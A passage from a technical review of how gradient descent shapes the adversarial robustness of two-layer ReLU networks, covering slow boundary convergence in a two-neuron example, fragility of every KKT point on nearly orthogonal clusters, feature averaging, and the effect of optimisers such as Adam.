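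The network's boundary approaches the centre slowly because gradient descent never corrects part of the initial weights. The network has four parameters, and the gradients from two points can change only two combinations of them. Training can only make those combinations so large that the rest of the initial weights no longer matters. The finite learning rate is not the cause, since gradient flow follows the same formula with time in place of ηt and is just as slow. Nor are the two data points alone, since a linear classifier wx + b trained on them converges faster. Its boundary approaches the centre at a rate of about 1/(t ln t), because the gradients shrink b towards 0.

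### How much robustness the delay costs

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran this training 10,000 times with η = 0.05, biases starting at zero and initial weights drawn from a Gaussian of variance 2. Only 2,368 runs reached a loss below ½ within 10,000 steps, and in all of them w₁ started positive and w₂ negative. If w₁ starts negative with b₁ = 0, neuron 1 is inactive on the point +1. The gradient from the other point leaves w₁ + b₁ unchanged, so the neuron stays inactive on +1.

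In about 10 per cent of the successful runs, the absolute value of C was above 1. The paper concludes that convergence is prohibitively slow, which is true for a target of 0.99, but the typical shortfall is small. The formula for the distribution of C gives a median absolute value of about 0.38, which puts the boundary roughly 0.03 from the centre after a million steps.

The paper also proves a bound for finite training times. If w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3, w₂ between −0.5 and 0, and both biases at zero, then with η up to 0.3 the boundary is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) from the centre at every step from 7/η onwards. After a million steps at η = 0.3 this guarantees a shortfall of only about 0.01. The true shortfall is larger. Following the update rules from w₁ = 2.85 and w₂ = −0.25 gives:

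| Steps at η = 0.3 | Boundary | Distance to the nearer point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| about 10⁵⁶ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With zero biases, the boundary starts at its most robust position, and training moves it away. Neuron 2 has the smaller output and therefore the larger gradient, so its bias grows faster. The network loses most of the robust distance in the first hundred steps and takes far longer to regain it, but the reduction is never much more than a fifth. For any start with zero biases and w₂ < 0 < w₁, and any η up to 0.5, the reduction stays below a third. The smaller output catches up with the larger one but never overtakes it, which keeps x* below (w₁ − |w₂|)/(3w₁ + |w₂|), computed from the initial weights, when w₁ > |w₂|.

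Badly placed initial biases make training take longer. A network that starts with w₁ = 10.5, b₁ = −9.5, w₂ = −0.52 and b₂ = 0.5 classifies both points correctly with a loss below ½, but its boundary is at 0.91. After a million steps at η = 0.3, the boundary is still at 0.44. The theorem covers both this start and the one in the table, since they converge at the same logarithmic rate. The training time in practice depends on the constant C, and the usual practice of starting biases at zero keeps C moderate.

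### Larger steps

Late in training, the learning rate matters only through ln(ηt), so a larger fixed rate helps little. In the example from the table, raising η from 0.3 to 10 puts the boundary at 0.07 instead of 0.09 after a million steps. The larger rate also makes the early damage worse. With η = 10, the first step alone raises m₂ from 0.25 to about 8 but m₁ only from 2.9 to 3.4, which moves the boundary out to 0.49.

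Normalised gradient descent divides each step by the current loss, so the steps no longer shrink as the loss falls. For linear classifiers, this improves the error in the weight vector's direction after t steps from order 1/log t to 1/t. Wang, Min and Wu (2023), in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling*, prove that under mild conditions on the data it does no better than 1/t. In their example, multiplying each input by its label gives two copies of the point (γ, s) and one of (γ, −s), and the max-margin direction is (1, 0). The first weight grows steadily, but the second settles near ln 2/(2s), where the gradients from the two sides balance. They instead multiply the whole weight vector by a constant above 1 at regular intervals, which makes the error shrink exponentially. Rescaling leaves the classifier unchanged but moves the second weight off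 its balance point, so the next gradient step pushes it back.

In the two-neuron network, once each neuron responds to one point, each normalised step soon raises both m₁ and m₂ by about η, and the boundary's distance from the centre shrinks like 1/t. Starting from the weights in the table, the boundary comes within 0.01 of the centre after about 420 steps instead of 10⁵⁶. Progressive rescaling does not carry over in the same way, because it also multiplies w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂, which no gradient step corrects. If the norm grows exponentially, the boundary stops short of the centre.

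These calculations assume that each neuron has already settled on its own point. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in ReLU networks, steps scaled up in this way can overshoot and permanently deactivate neurons. If a neuron is active on two similar inputs with opposite labels, one large step away from the first input can leave it inactive on both. If no other input activates it, its weights never change again. Lyu and Li limited the size of their loss-scaled steps by checking the training loss after every pass through the data. If the loss had not fallen, they reduced the learning rate and ran another pass.

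The theory for large fixed steps covers networks smoother than ReLU networks. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the loss is below a threshold inversely proportional to the step size η, it falls steadily and the parameter-space margin grows almost without interruption. To show that training reaches this threshold, the paper assumes linearly separable data and an activation whose slope stays well away from zero, because otherwise a neuron may stop receiving gradients. With a suitably large η, the loss then falls like 1/t² in the number of steps t, instead of 1/t, ignoring logarithms. The theorem gives no rate for the distance between the inputs and the decision boundary.

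Large steps do not always speed up adversarial training, even for linear classifiers. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that, under ℓ∞ perturbations, training converges to a robust max-margin direction at every constant learning rate, with an error of order ln ln t/ln t, which is the best possible rate in general. But for any T, it also constructs a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the learning rate. The dataset is a single input with a 2 in its first coordinate and a tiny value in each of 16T⁴ others. A robust classifier gives no weight to the tiny coordinates because the attack can reverse their signs. Gradient descent instead makes their weights jump back and forth across zero, and their combined effect under attack outweighs the progress on the first coordinate. The dataset has to grow with T. On any fixed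 dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the loss tends to zero.

The same paper reports experiments with four types of neural network on CIFAR-10. In standard training, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights usually hovered around 2/η. In adversarial training, it first rose and then gradually fell. However, low curvature with respect to the weights does not measure robustness to changes in the input.

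### Adam

Sign gradient descent avoids the problem in the two-neuron network. It raises b₁ and b₂ by the same amount, so b₂ − b₁ never changes, and a network that starts with zero biases keeps its boundary exactly at the centre. With other starting biases, the boundary's distance from the centre shrinks as 1/t.

Adam resembles sign gradient descent under some learning-rate schedules but not others. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analyse a continuous-time version of Adam with a learning rate proportional to a power of the time t. For smooth two-layer homogeneous networks, Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest single weight if the rate decays faster than 1/√t and the direction of the weights converges. *Flavors of Margin* establishes the same bias for sign gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi also prove that, for linear networks with more than two layers, Adam with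 a constant rate does not maximise the margin in any fixed norm. The direction it converges to depends on the initial weights.

A guarantee derived for gradient flow may therefore fail under Adam, and one derived for Adam may fail under a different schedule. These results concern margins in parameter space. How fast Adam moves a ReLU network's decision boundary away from the data appears to be an open question.

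Experiments from 2025 that link the optimiser to robustness mostly don't test worst-case perturbations. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the label in training but not reliably afterwards. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that large learning rates also helped against such correlations. A network can cope when these correlations change and still be fragile under worst-case perturbations.

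### When to stop

In the two-neuron example, step 100 is close to the worst moment to stop, and every later step helps a little. But the example has no unseen inputs, so we cannot use it to predict whether stopping early helps or harms robust accuracy on new data.

Lyu and Li measured the effect of prolonged standard training on a convolutional network for handwritten digits. They saved the network at five points, as its loss fell from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁸², and attacked each version with ℓ2 perturbations. Between passes 38 and 935 through the data, the parameter-space margin grew eightfold. Robust accuracy rose on the training images, and on the test images it rose for perturbations larger than about 0.2 (a typical image has norm around 9, with pixel values between 0 and 1). Between passes 935 and 10,000, the margin grew another 2.6-fold, but robust accuracy improved only marginally, and at some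 perturbation sizes not at all. Accuracy on unperturbed test images fell from 99.3 to 99.1 per cent over the whole run. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's output may also have become more sensitive to changes in the input, which would cancel part of the gain in margin.

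## Nearly orthogonal clusters: every max-margin solution is fragile

For two points on a line, gradient flow converges to the most robust classifier, but slowly. For many inputs in nearly perpendicular directions, it converges to a fragile one. Vardi and colleagues proved this in 2022 for robustness at the training inputs, and Frei and colleagues extended the result in 2023 to new inputs from Gaussian clusters. Both proofs show that every KKT point of the max-margin problem is fragile. Gradient flow converges to one of these points once it has fitted the data, so the proofs don't need to follow the weights during training.

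Throughout this section, training inputs and cluster centres have norm √d.

### One neuron for each input

Let p be the largest absolute value of xᵢ·xⱼ over all pairs of different training inputs. It is 0 if the inputs are all perpendicular, and it would be d if two of them were equal or opposite. Vardi and colleagues first show that a robust network exists whenever p is at most ρd for some constant ρ below 1. The network has one neuron per input. Neuron j has output weight yⱼ and

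wⱼ = 2xⱼ/((1 − ρ)d), bⱼ = −(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

The neuron's pre-activation, wⱼ·x + bⱼ, equals 1 at xⱼ and is at most −1 at every other training input, so exactly one neuron is active on each training input. A perturbation of length (1 − ρ)√d/4 changes a pre-activation by at most ½, too little to switch any neuron on or off. The network is therefore robust at every training input to perturbations of this size, which is of the largest possible order.

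The condition on p is mild. If the inputs are uniformly random points on the sphere and their number is polynomial in d, their inner products are very likely below √d log d.

### Ten thousand perpendicular inputs

The hundred-input example from the start of the report becomes more extreme in higher dimensions. Let d = 10,000, and let the i-th of 10,000 inputs have 100 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, with half the inputs in each class. The robust network, whose neurons are now max(0, 0.02xⱼ − 1), withstands any perturbation shorter than 50. A perturbation of length 2√2, about 2.8, can still change the answer of the network without biases, whose neurons are max(0, 0.01xⱼ).

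Training doesn't end at either of these hand-built networks, because neither is a KKT point. At a KKT point, the same coefficients aᵢ determine a neuron's input weights, w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, and its bias, b = Σᵢ aᵢ. The robust neuron has w = 0.0002xⱼ, so its bias would have to be 0.0002, but it is −1. The neuron without a bias comes closer, since its bias of 0 is only 0.0001 away from the required value.

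When the inputs are perpendicular, no neuron at a KKT point can have a negative bias. Consider a neuron with a positive output weight. Its coefficients are zero or positive on inputs of class +1 and zero or negative on inputs of class −1, so a negative bias b requires a negative coefficient aᵢ on some input xᵢ of class −1. The pre-activation at xᵢ is aᵢd + b, which is then negative, so the neuron is inactive on xᵢ. But a neuron's coefficient is zero on any input where it is inactive, which contradicts aᵢ being negative. The same argument, with the classes exchanged, covers neurons with negative output weights. It follows that no neuron in a KKT network for these data has a negative pre-activation at any training input, whereas the robust network depends on neurons with pre-activations well below zero.

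The simplest KKT network has two neurons, which we can write with output weights +1 and −1. The positive neuron has input weight 0.0075 on each coordinate that belongs to class +1, −0.0025 on each coordinate that belongs to class −1, and a bias of 0.25. Its pre-activation is 1 on inputs of class +1 and exactly 0 on the others. The negative neuron is its mirror image. Wherever both neurons are active, the biases cancel and the network computes

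N(x) = 0.01 × (sum of the class +1 coordinates − sum of the class −1 coordinates).

This is also the max-margin linear classifier for the same data. An attacker can move a class +1 input to the boundary by subtracting 0.01 from every class +1 coordinate and adding 0.01 to every class −1 coordinate. The perturbation has length 1, while the input has length 100.

| Network | Bias | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
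|---|---|---|
| One neuron per input, robust | −1 | 50 |
| One neuron per input, smaller weights | 0 | 1.4 |
| Two neurons, KKT point | 0.25 | 1 |

### Why every KKT point is fragile

The general theorem of Vardi and colleagues allows inputs that are not exactly perpendicular, provided there are at most

m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1))

of them. Let c be the smaller class's share of the inputs, and let u = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the inputs of class +1 minus the sum of the inputs of class −1. Then for every KKT point, a perturbation z = ηu reverses the network's answer on the whole training set. The output is −1 or less at xᵢ − z for every input of class +1, and 1 or more at xᵢ + z for every input of class −1. The length of z is of order √(d/(c²m)).

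The proof first shows that every input is on the margin, meaning that its correct-class output is exactly 1. Suppose some input's output exceeded 1. Its coefficient would then be zero in every neuron, so its output would come entirely from its small overlaps with the other inputs. Each unit of another input's coefficient adds at most p + 1 to that output, with p from the inner product and 1 from the bias. For the overlaps to total more than 1, some other input must have a total coefficient above 3/(d + 1). But that input adds d + 1 to its own output per unit of coefficient, and the limit on m keeps the interference from all the others below two-thirds of its own contribution. Its output would therefore also exceed 1, which would force its coefficient to be zero and contradict its being above 3/(d + 1).

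When a class +1 input moves in the direction −u, the pre-activations of the neurons with positive output weights, which support the correct answer, fall or stay the same. The input weights of these neurons are positive multiples of class +1 inputs minus positive multiples of class −1 inputs, so they point broadly along u. The limit on m ensures that the small inner products cannot reverse this.

The neurons with negative output weights point broadly along −u, so the move raises their pre-activations. A neuron of this kind that is inactive at the input does not affect the output at the start of the move. But its pre-activation is never far below zero, because only the small overlaps between inputs can make it negative. Moving by (p + 1)/(d − mp) times u is enough to activate all of these neurons, and moving further lowers the output.

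The output falls quickly from there because the opposing neurons must output −1 at every input of class −1, which requires their total coefficient to be at least of order cm/d. A further move of order 1/(cm) times u therefore lowers the output from 1 to −1. Since u has length about √(md), the whole perturbation has length of order √(d/(c²m)). The direction u overlaps with every training input, so more inputs make the network more sensitive along u, and the radius shrinks as 1/√m.

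For 3,332 perpendicular inputs in dimension 10,000, split evenly between the two classes, the perturbation in the proof has length about 9. The paper's simplified bound, 18√(2d)/(c√m), is about ten times larger. The example with 10,000 inputs exceeds the limit on m, but the argument still works when the inputs are exactly perpendicular. Let S be the total coefficient of the class −1 inputs in the opposing neurons. These neurons must produce a combined output of at least 1 at each of the 5,000 class −1 inputs. Adding up these requirements gives (10,000 + 5,000)S ≥ 5,000, so S is at least ⅓. A perturbation of length 3 along u therefore brings every KKT network, regardless of width, to the boundary or past it.

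### One perturbation for all inputs and all networks

The proof uses only totals over the neurons with positive output weights and over those with negative ones, so its guarantee of fragility is the same for a network of 100 neurons as for one of a million. The guarantee also holds for any initial weights, provided gradient flow fits the data, because the theorem covers every KKT point that gradient flow could approach.

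The perturbation z depends only on the training set, so an attacker who has the training data can compute it without seeing the network. The same z works against every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could reach on those data. Vardi and colleagues connect this to universal perturbations, each of which changes a network's answer on many inputs, and to transferable perturbations, which are found by attacking one network but also work on others. Researchers had already observed both in practice.

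The attacker has to choose the sign by class, subtracting z from inputs of class +1 and adding it to inputs of class −1. Subtracting z from every input would push the class −1 inputs further to the class −1 side of the decision boundary, and the network would assign the whole training set to class −1.

### Experiments with larger datasets

In dimension 10,000, only about a dozen random inputs satisfy the limit on m, because the largest inner product among them is around 250. The perturbation in the proof then has length about 200, twice the norm of the inputs, so the theorem is uninformative in this case. It becomes informative only in much higher dimensions, where about √d/log d random inputs give a perturbation of order d^(1/4), up to logarithms.

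Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger datasets. They drew inputs uniformly from the sphere of radius √d, with d from 100 to 1,000, and gave them random labels. The number of inputs ranged from √d to d^1.5, or about 32 to 32,000 for d = 1,000. The networks had 1,000 neurons. To approach the KKT point in reasonable time, they started the learning rate at 10⁻⁵ and raised it by 10 per cent every 100 steps until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

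The researchers counted an input as on the margin if its output was within 10 per cent of the smallest output. All inputs were on the margin when there were √d of them, and at least 92 per cent were when there were more. They then moved the margin inputs along the sum of yᵢxᵢ over that group and recorded the shortest perturbation that flipped the predicted label of every one. It was much shorter than √d in all the experiments. With d inputs, changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

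These results support the authors' conjecture that the limit on m comes from the proof technique. They also cover data that no linear classifier can fit, since more than about 2d random inputs with random labels are almost never linearly separable. However, the explicit robust network needs one neuron per input. For the largest datasets it would be much wider than the trained networks, so the construction does not show that a robust network of 1,000 neurons exists for them.

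The paper also proves a theorem that limits the number of inputs on the margin but not the size of the dataset. It would cover data in which a few inputs determine the network, but the experiments suggest that random data do not have this property. Frei and colleagues note that it is hard to tell in advance when the condition on margin inputs will hold.

### From training inputs to clusters

The 2022 theorem leaves open whether new inputs are equally easy to attack, and whether fragility requires fewer training inputs than dimensions. Frei and colleagues resolved both questions for a mixture of k Gaussian clusters. An input is a randomly chosen cluster centre μ⁽ʲ⁾ of norm √d plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every coordinate, with σ at most 1. All inputs in a cluster share its label. If p is now the largest absolute inner product between two centres, the assumption is

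k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10.

The more clusters there are, the less correlated their centres can be. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of clusters k can be about √d when σ = 1 and the centres are chosen at random on the sphere, and about d when the centres are exactly perpendicular and σ = 1/√d. If k stays nearly constant, the inner products between centres can be almost as large as d.

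A robust network for these data has one neuron per cluster, with

vⱼ = y⁽ʲ⁾, wⱼ = 4μ⁽ʲ⁾/d, bⱼ = −2.

On a typical input from cluster j, neuron j's pre-activation is near 2, and every other neuron's is well below zero. The network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly and withstands perturbations of length √d/8. When the noise is small, the actual robust radius is close to √d/2.

For the negative result, suppose the training set has at least k ln² d examples, enough to make it very likely that every cluster is represented. (The theorem also sets an upper limit on the number of examples, but it grows faster than any power of d.) With high probability over the training set, every KKT point then has two properties:

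1. The network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, however many neurons it has.
2. A single vector z = η Σⱼ y⁽ʲ⁾μ⁽ʲ⁾, of length at most of order √(d/(c²k)), flips its answer on nearly all new inputs. Here c is the smaller class's share of the clusters, and the attacker again chooses the sign by class.

If c is fixed, the trained network's radius shrinks relative to √d as k grows, while the robust network's radius stays of order √d. When k is of order √d, the perturbation has length about d^(1/4), up to logarithms.

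Both properties arise because the KKT conditions spread weight over the clusters. In the 2022 proof, every training input is on the margin. In clustered data, an input may have a coefficient of zero because its neighbours carry the weight, so Frei and colleagues work with the total coefficient of each cluster. They show that, within the neurons that support a class, the totals for all of that class's clusters are of similar size. A new input has an inner product of about d with every training example from its own cluster and a much smaller one with the rest, so its own cluster determines the sign of the output. But the network also responds to movement towards or away from every other cluster, and the attacker uses all these directions at once.

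Frei and colleagues compare this with the linear classifier w = (1/d) Σⱼ y⁽ʲ⁾μ⁽ʲ⁾. Its output has magnitude about 1 on a typical input and its weights have norm about √(k/d), so a perturbation of size about √(d/k) reaches the decision boundary. Near any typical input, the robust network is sensitive to the direction of only one cluster, whereas the linear classifier is sensitive to all k. KKT networks behave like the linear classifier even though they have enough neurons to be more robust. For the perpendicular inputs above, the two-neuron KKT network equals the linear classifier near the training data.

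With σ = 1/√d, inputs from the same cluster are a distance of order 1 apart, and inputs from different clusters are a distance of order √d apart. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is then accurate on new inputs and withstands perturbations of order √d. The fragility therefore does not come from a shortage of data or from difficulty in finding a robust rule.

### How many clusters the theorem needs

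The result is asymptotic in d and k, and the explicit constants in the proof are large. In dimension 10,000 with σ = 1, the assumption fails for any number of clusters. At that noise level, two perpendicular clusters satisfy it only if the dimension is at least about 1.4 million. With σ = 0.01, the assumption holds for up to 26 perpendicular clusters in dimension 10,000, but the proof's perturbation then has length about 450, more than four times the norm of the centres. For perpendicular centres, the perturbation is shorter than √d/8 only with more than about 20,000 clusters.

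The real perturbation is probably much shorter. For 26 clusters it should be near the linear classifier's √(d/k), about 20, compared with nearly 50 for the robust network. This gap is a factor of two or three, and it widens with the number of clusters.

The dependence on c also seems to be an artifact of the proof. If only one of many clusters belongs to class +1, then c = 1/k and the bound exceeds √d, so the theorem does not guarantee any fragility. But solving the KKT conditions directly for two neurons and 2,000 perpendicular inputs in dimension 10,000, with only one input labeled +1, gives a network with a radius of about 2.7. This is only slightly larger than the 2.2 for evenly split labels.

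A more basic restriction is that the assumption makes the data linearly separable. With high probability, the sign of Σⱼ y⁽ʲ⁾μ⁽ʲ⁾·x is the correct label. One can therefore read the theorem as showing that the ReLU network fails to improve on this linear classifier's robustness. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results also hold with many more clusters, when no linear classifier can separate the classes. The 2022 experiments with d^1.5 random inputs suggest the same for robustness at the training inputs.

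### Deeper networks, other optimisers and finite training time

Both theorems combine two facts: gradient flow converges to a KKT point, and every KKT point is fragile on the data in question. Later work has extended the first fact much further than the second. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves that gradient descent converges in direction to a KKT point for a broad class of nearly homogeneous deep networks, provided the data satisfy a strong separability condition. The class includes networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. But no one appears to have proved that the KKT points of these deeper networks are fragile, or to have extended the two-layer result to more strongly correlated clusters.

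The two-layer proof does not carry over directly to deeper networks, because it relies on each neuron's input weights being a combination of training inputs. This still holds for the first layer, but later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, and near-perpendicular inputs need not produce near-perpendicular outputs.

The closest recent result on convolutional networks concerns those with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 95 per cent, one gradient step of bounded length in the input flips the sign of such a network's output. The proof requires a smooth activation, so it does not cover ReLU. Vardi and colleagues observe that earlier theorems about random weights may not hold after training, and the same caveat applies here.

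They also ask whether another optimiser might be biased towards robust networks. *Flavors of Margin* and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describe the solutions that other optimisers tend towards, using the max-margin problem with a different norm on the weights. (Muon is an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix.) With a non-Euclidean norm, the weighted sum of gradients in the first KKT condition equals a subgradient (a generalised derivative) of ½‖θ‖² instead of θ itself, so a neuron's input weights need not be a combination of training inputs. The fragility proofs therefore do not apply to these optimisers, but the resulting networks may still be fragile.

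The theorems describe networks in the limit of infinite training time. After a finite time, the weights satisfy the KKT conditions only approximately, and *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses such approximate KKT points to describe a trained network. Slow convergence delays robustness in the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues. On nearly perpendicular clusters, it could in principle delay fragility instead, so a network whose training stops early might still be robust. *Feature Averaging* rules this out for perpendicular clusters and small random initial weights by analyzing gradient descent over a finite number of steps.

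## The same clusters from a small random start: neurons average the clusters

The KKT theorems prove that the trained network is fragile, but they do not determine which network training produces. *Feature Averaging* determines this for exactly perpendicular clusters and a small random start. Every neuron ends up pointing along the average of its class's cluster centres, as Min and Vidal had conjectured.

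As before, the cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ have norm √d, and the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. The two classes have similar numbers of clusters.

### Neurons turn before they grow

While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero on every training example, so the loss has nearly the same slope at each of them. The gradient for a neuron then depends only on which examples activate it, and the neurons don't influence one another. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, describe how a neuron's direction moves under gradient flow:

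d/dt (w/‖w‖) ≈ ± P(Σ yᵢxᵢ), summed over the examples that activate the neuron.

The sign is that of the neuron's output weight, and P removes the part of the sum that lies along w. A positive neuron (one with a positive output weight) therefore turns towards the class +1 examples that activate it and away from the class −1 examples that do. Negative neurons do the opposite. If the output weights also train, a neuron's norm grows exponentially from its initial size s, so it takes a time of order log(1/s) to become large. If s is small enough, the neuron has time to finish turning first. Researchers call this phase early alignment.

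Min and colleagues prove that alignment finishes in time when inner products are positive between inputs with the same label and negative between inputs with different labels. Their bound on the time alignment takes grows to infinity as these inner products approach zero, so the result does not cover perpendicular clusters. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, analyse exactly perpendicular inputs, but with squared loss. After the alignment phase, the neurons of one class grow until they fit its labels, while the others stay small. Then the neurons of the other class grow. As the initial scale tends to zero, the trained weights approach the smallest weights that fit the data.

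The smallest weights are those that average the clusters. To output 1 on each of K perpendicular inputs of norm 1, a single neuron pointing along their sum needs a squared norm of 2√K, counting its output weight, while using one neuron per input requires a total of 2K. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), extending early alignment to networks with more than two layers remains widely open.

### Noise within the clusters activates every neuron

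A neuron gets no gradient from an example that does not activate it. Suppose the training set contains only the cluster centres, and w·μⱼ starts negative for some positive neuron. The other centres are perpendicular to μⱼ, so moving the neuron towards them leaves w·μⱼ unchanged. The neuron therefore averages only the clusters of its class that activated it at the start, about half of them.

Boursier and colleagues therefore assume that for each class, at least one neuron of the matching sign starts active on all of the class's inputs, which is likely in a wide network. Min and Vidal trained a ReLU network of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters, six of them positive, with very little noise. About 1,000 neurons start with a positive output weight, and one in 64 of these, or about 16, starts active on all six positive centres. These neurons grow fastest, because a neuron's growth rate is proportional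 to the length of the sum it follows. After training, the neurons that contributed most to the output each pointed along one of the two class averages.

With more noise, every neuron can average its whole class. In *Feature Averaging*, the noise in an input is about as long as the cluster centre. If w·μⱼ starts one standard deviation below zero, about 16 per cent of the examples in cluster j still activate the neuron because of their noise. These examples pull the neuron towards μⱼ, which raises its pre-activation on the rest of the cluster. The initial weights are so small that the first gradient step outweighs them, and the proof shows that from then on every positive neuron is active on every class +1 example. In the paper's synthetic experiment, the first step changes a typical pre-activation by about twenty times its initial size.

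A positive neuron also starts active on some class −1 examples, but training soon makes it inactive on them, as in the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues. The total contribution of these examples to the neuron's weights stays close to zero.

### Why the clusters get equal weight

The proof writes a neuron's weights as its initial weights, plus λⱼμⱼ/d for each cluster j, plus small multiples of the noise vectors in the training examples. For a cluster of the neuron's own class, each gradient step raises λⱼ by

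(ηd/(nm)) × the sum of 1/(1 + e^(qᵢ)) over the examples i in cluster j,

where n is the number of training examples, m is the number of neurons for each class, and qᵢ is the correct-class output on example i.

The output on an example from cluster j is about λⱼ, and each cluster has close to n/k examples. As in the two-neuron network, smaller outputs catch up with larger ones, so all the coefficients stay nearly equal. After t steps, each is roughly log(ηt).

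### The theorem and its conditions

The network has 2m neurons. Their output weights stay fixed at 1/m for half of them and −1/m for the rest, while gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the input weights and biases. The theorem requires:

- a dimension d of at least order k¹⁰
- at least order k⁷ training examples (the upper limit grows faster than any power of d)
- a number of neurons proportional to k
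- a learning rate η of at most order 1/d²
- initial weights and biases with a variance of at most order η/k⁵.

It covers every number of steps from order 1/η up to about e^(√k), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With probability tending to 1 as k grows:

1. The network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly.
2. Every neuron's weights are close to λ Σⱼ μⱼ/d, where the sum runs over the clusters of its class and λ is the same for all neurons. The biases are close to zero.
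3. A perturbation of length of order √(d/k) changes the answer on nearly all new inputs.

This proves Min and Vidal's conjecture in a modified setting. Their conjecture is about gradient flow on a network without biases, where the output weights are also trained.

The range of steps is empty unless k is very large. The dimension d is at least of order k¹⁰ and the learning rate η is at most of order 1/d², so 1/η, which sets the lower limit, is at least of order k²⁰. With every constant set to 1 and logarithmic factors ignored, the upper limit, e^(√k), exceeds k²⁰ only for more than about 46,000 clusters. Both limits come from the proof technique. In the synthetic experiment, the update rule gives outputs of 1 after about 44 steps, although 1/η is 1,000. The upper limit exists because the proof's error terms grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it does not indicate that the network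 becomes robust later.

### How robust the averaging network is

Let u₊ be the sum of the class +1 centres and u₋ the sum of the class −1 centres. Up to a positive factor, the averaging network is

N(x) = max(0, u₊·x) − max(0, u₋·x).

At a centre of class +1, the first term is d, and the second neuron is exactly at its activation threshold. Suppose class +1 has k₊ of the k clusters and class −1 has the other k₋. The perturbation −a·u₊ + b·u₋ lowers the first neuron's pre-activation by a·k₊·d and raises the second neuron's by b·k₋·d. It reaches the decision boundary when a·k₊ + b·k₋ = 1. The shortest such perturbation has a = b = 1/k and length √(d/k), regardless of how the clusters are split between the classes.

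Two centres of opposite classes are √(2d) apart, so no classifier can have a radius above √(d/2) at both. For d = 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) and k = 10, every centre has norm 55.4. The averaging network's radius is 17.5, while the best possible is 39.2. The best possible radius is √(k/2) times the averaging network's, so the gap widens as the number of clusters grows.

The noise in a new input also has length about 55, three times the averaging network's radius. But it changes the distance to the boundary by only about 1, because its direction is random and therefore nearly orthogonal to u₊ and u₋.

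The theorem's constant is looser. For classes of equal size, the proof uses a perturbation of length 4√(d/k), which is about 70 in this example and exceeds the norm of the centres.

### Training on cluster labels

Min and Vidal's remedy replaces the ReLU with a pReLU and keeps the two class labels, whereas *Feature Averaging* keeps the ReLU and labels every training example with its cluster. The network then has k outputs, each the average of a small group of ReLU neurons without biases. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities p₁, …, pₖ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For the original two-class problem, the classifier subtracts the total probability of the class −1 clusters from that of the class +1 clusters.

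From a small random start, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss (the negative log of the correct cluster's probability) now produces feature decoupling. Under the same conditions on the data and the initial weights, but after at least order k⁸/η steps, every neuron in group j is close to λμⱼ/d. The network's two-class answer is correct on nearly all new inputs under perturbations of order √d.

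The gradients at the start of training explain the difference. Every pⱼ begins near 1/k, so examples from cluster j pull the neurons of group j towards μⱼ with strength 1 − 1/k, and examples from every other cluster push them away with strength 1/k. With two class labels, all the clusters of a class pull on the same neurons, but with cluster labels, the other clusters of the class push them away, and the neurons soon become inactive on those clusters.

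As λ grows, the softmax depends increasingly on the largest output alone. The boundary then approaches the midpoint between opposing centres, and the radius at a centre tends to √(d/2). The proof guarantees only √d/10, which is 5.5 for d = 3,072. This is less than the averaging network's actual radius, and the guarantee exceeds √(d/k) only when there are more than 100 clusters.

A network can fit the cluster labels without being robust. *Feature Averaging* constructs one with one neuron per output, in which neuron j points along μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. On an input from cluster j, output j is about 2d, the other outputs of that class are about d, and those of the opposite class are near zero. The network classifies almost every input into the correct cluster, and its training loss is close to zero. Yet with equal classes, its radius at a centre is only 2√(d/(k + 6)),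 which for many clusters is about twice the averaging network's radius and far below √(d/2). Gradient descent from a small start produces the decoupled network instead, which also fits the cluster labels.

### Experiments

The synthetic experiment uses ten clusters, five in each class, and five neurons for each class. It lies far outside most of the theorem's conditions, even with every constant set to 1:

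| Quantity | Condition for k = 10 | Synthetic run |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | at least 10¹⁰ | 3,072 |
| Training examples n | at least 10⁷ | 1,000 |
| Learning rate η | at most 1/d², about 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| Variance of initial weights | at most η/k⁵ = 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gradient steps | at least 1/η = 1,000 | 100 |

Feature averaging still appeared, as each neuron had nearly the same cosine similarity with all five centres of its class and a smaller one with the other five centres. When the network was trained on cluster labels, the weights for each output aligned with a single centre.

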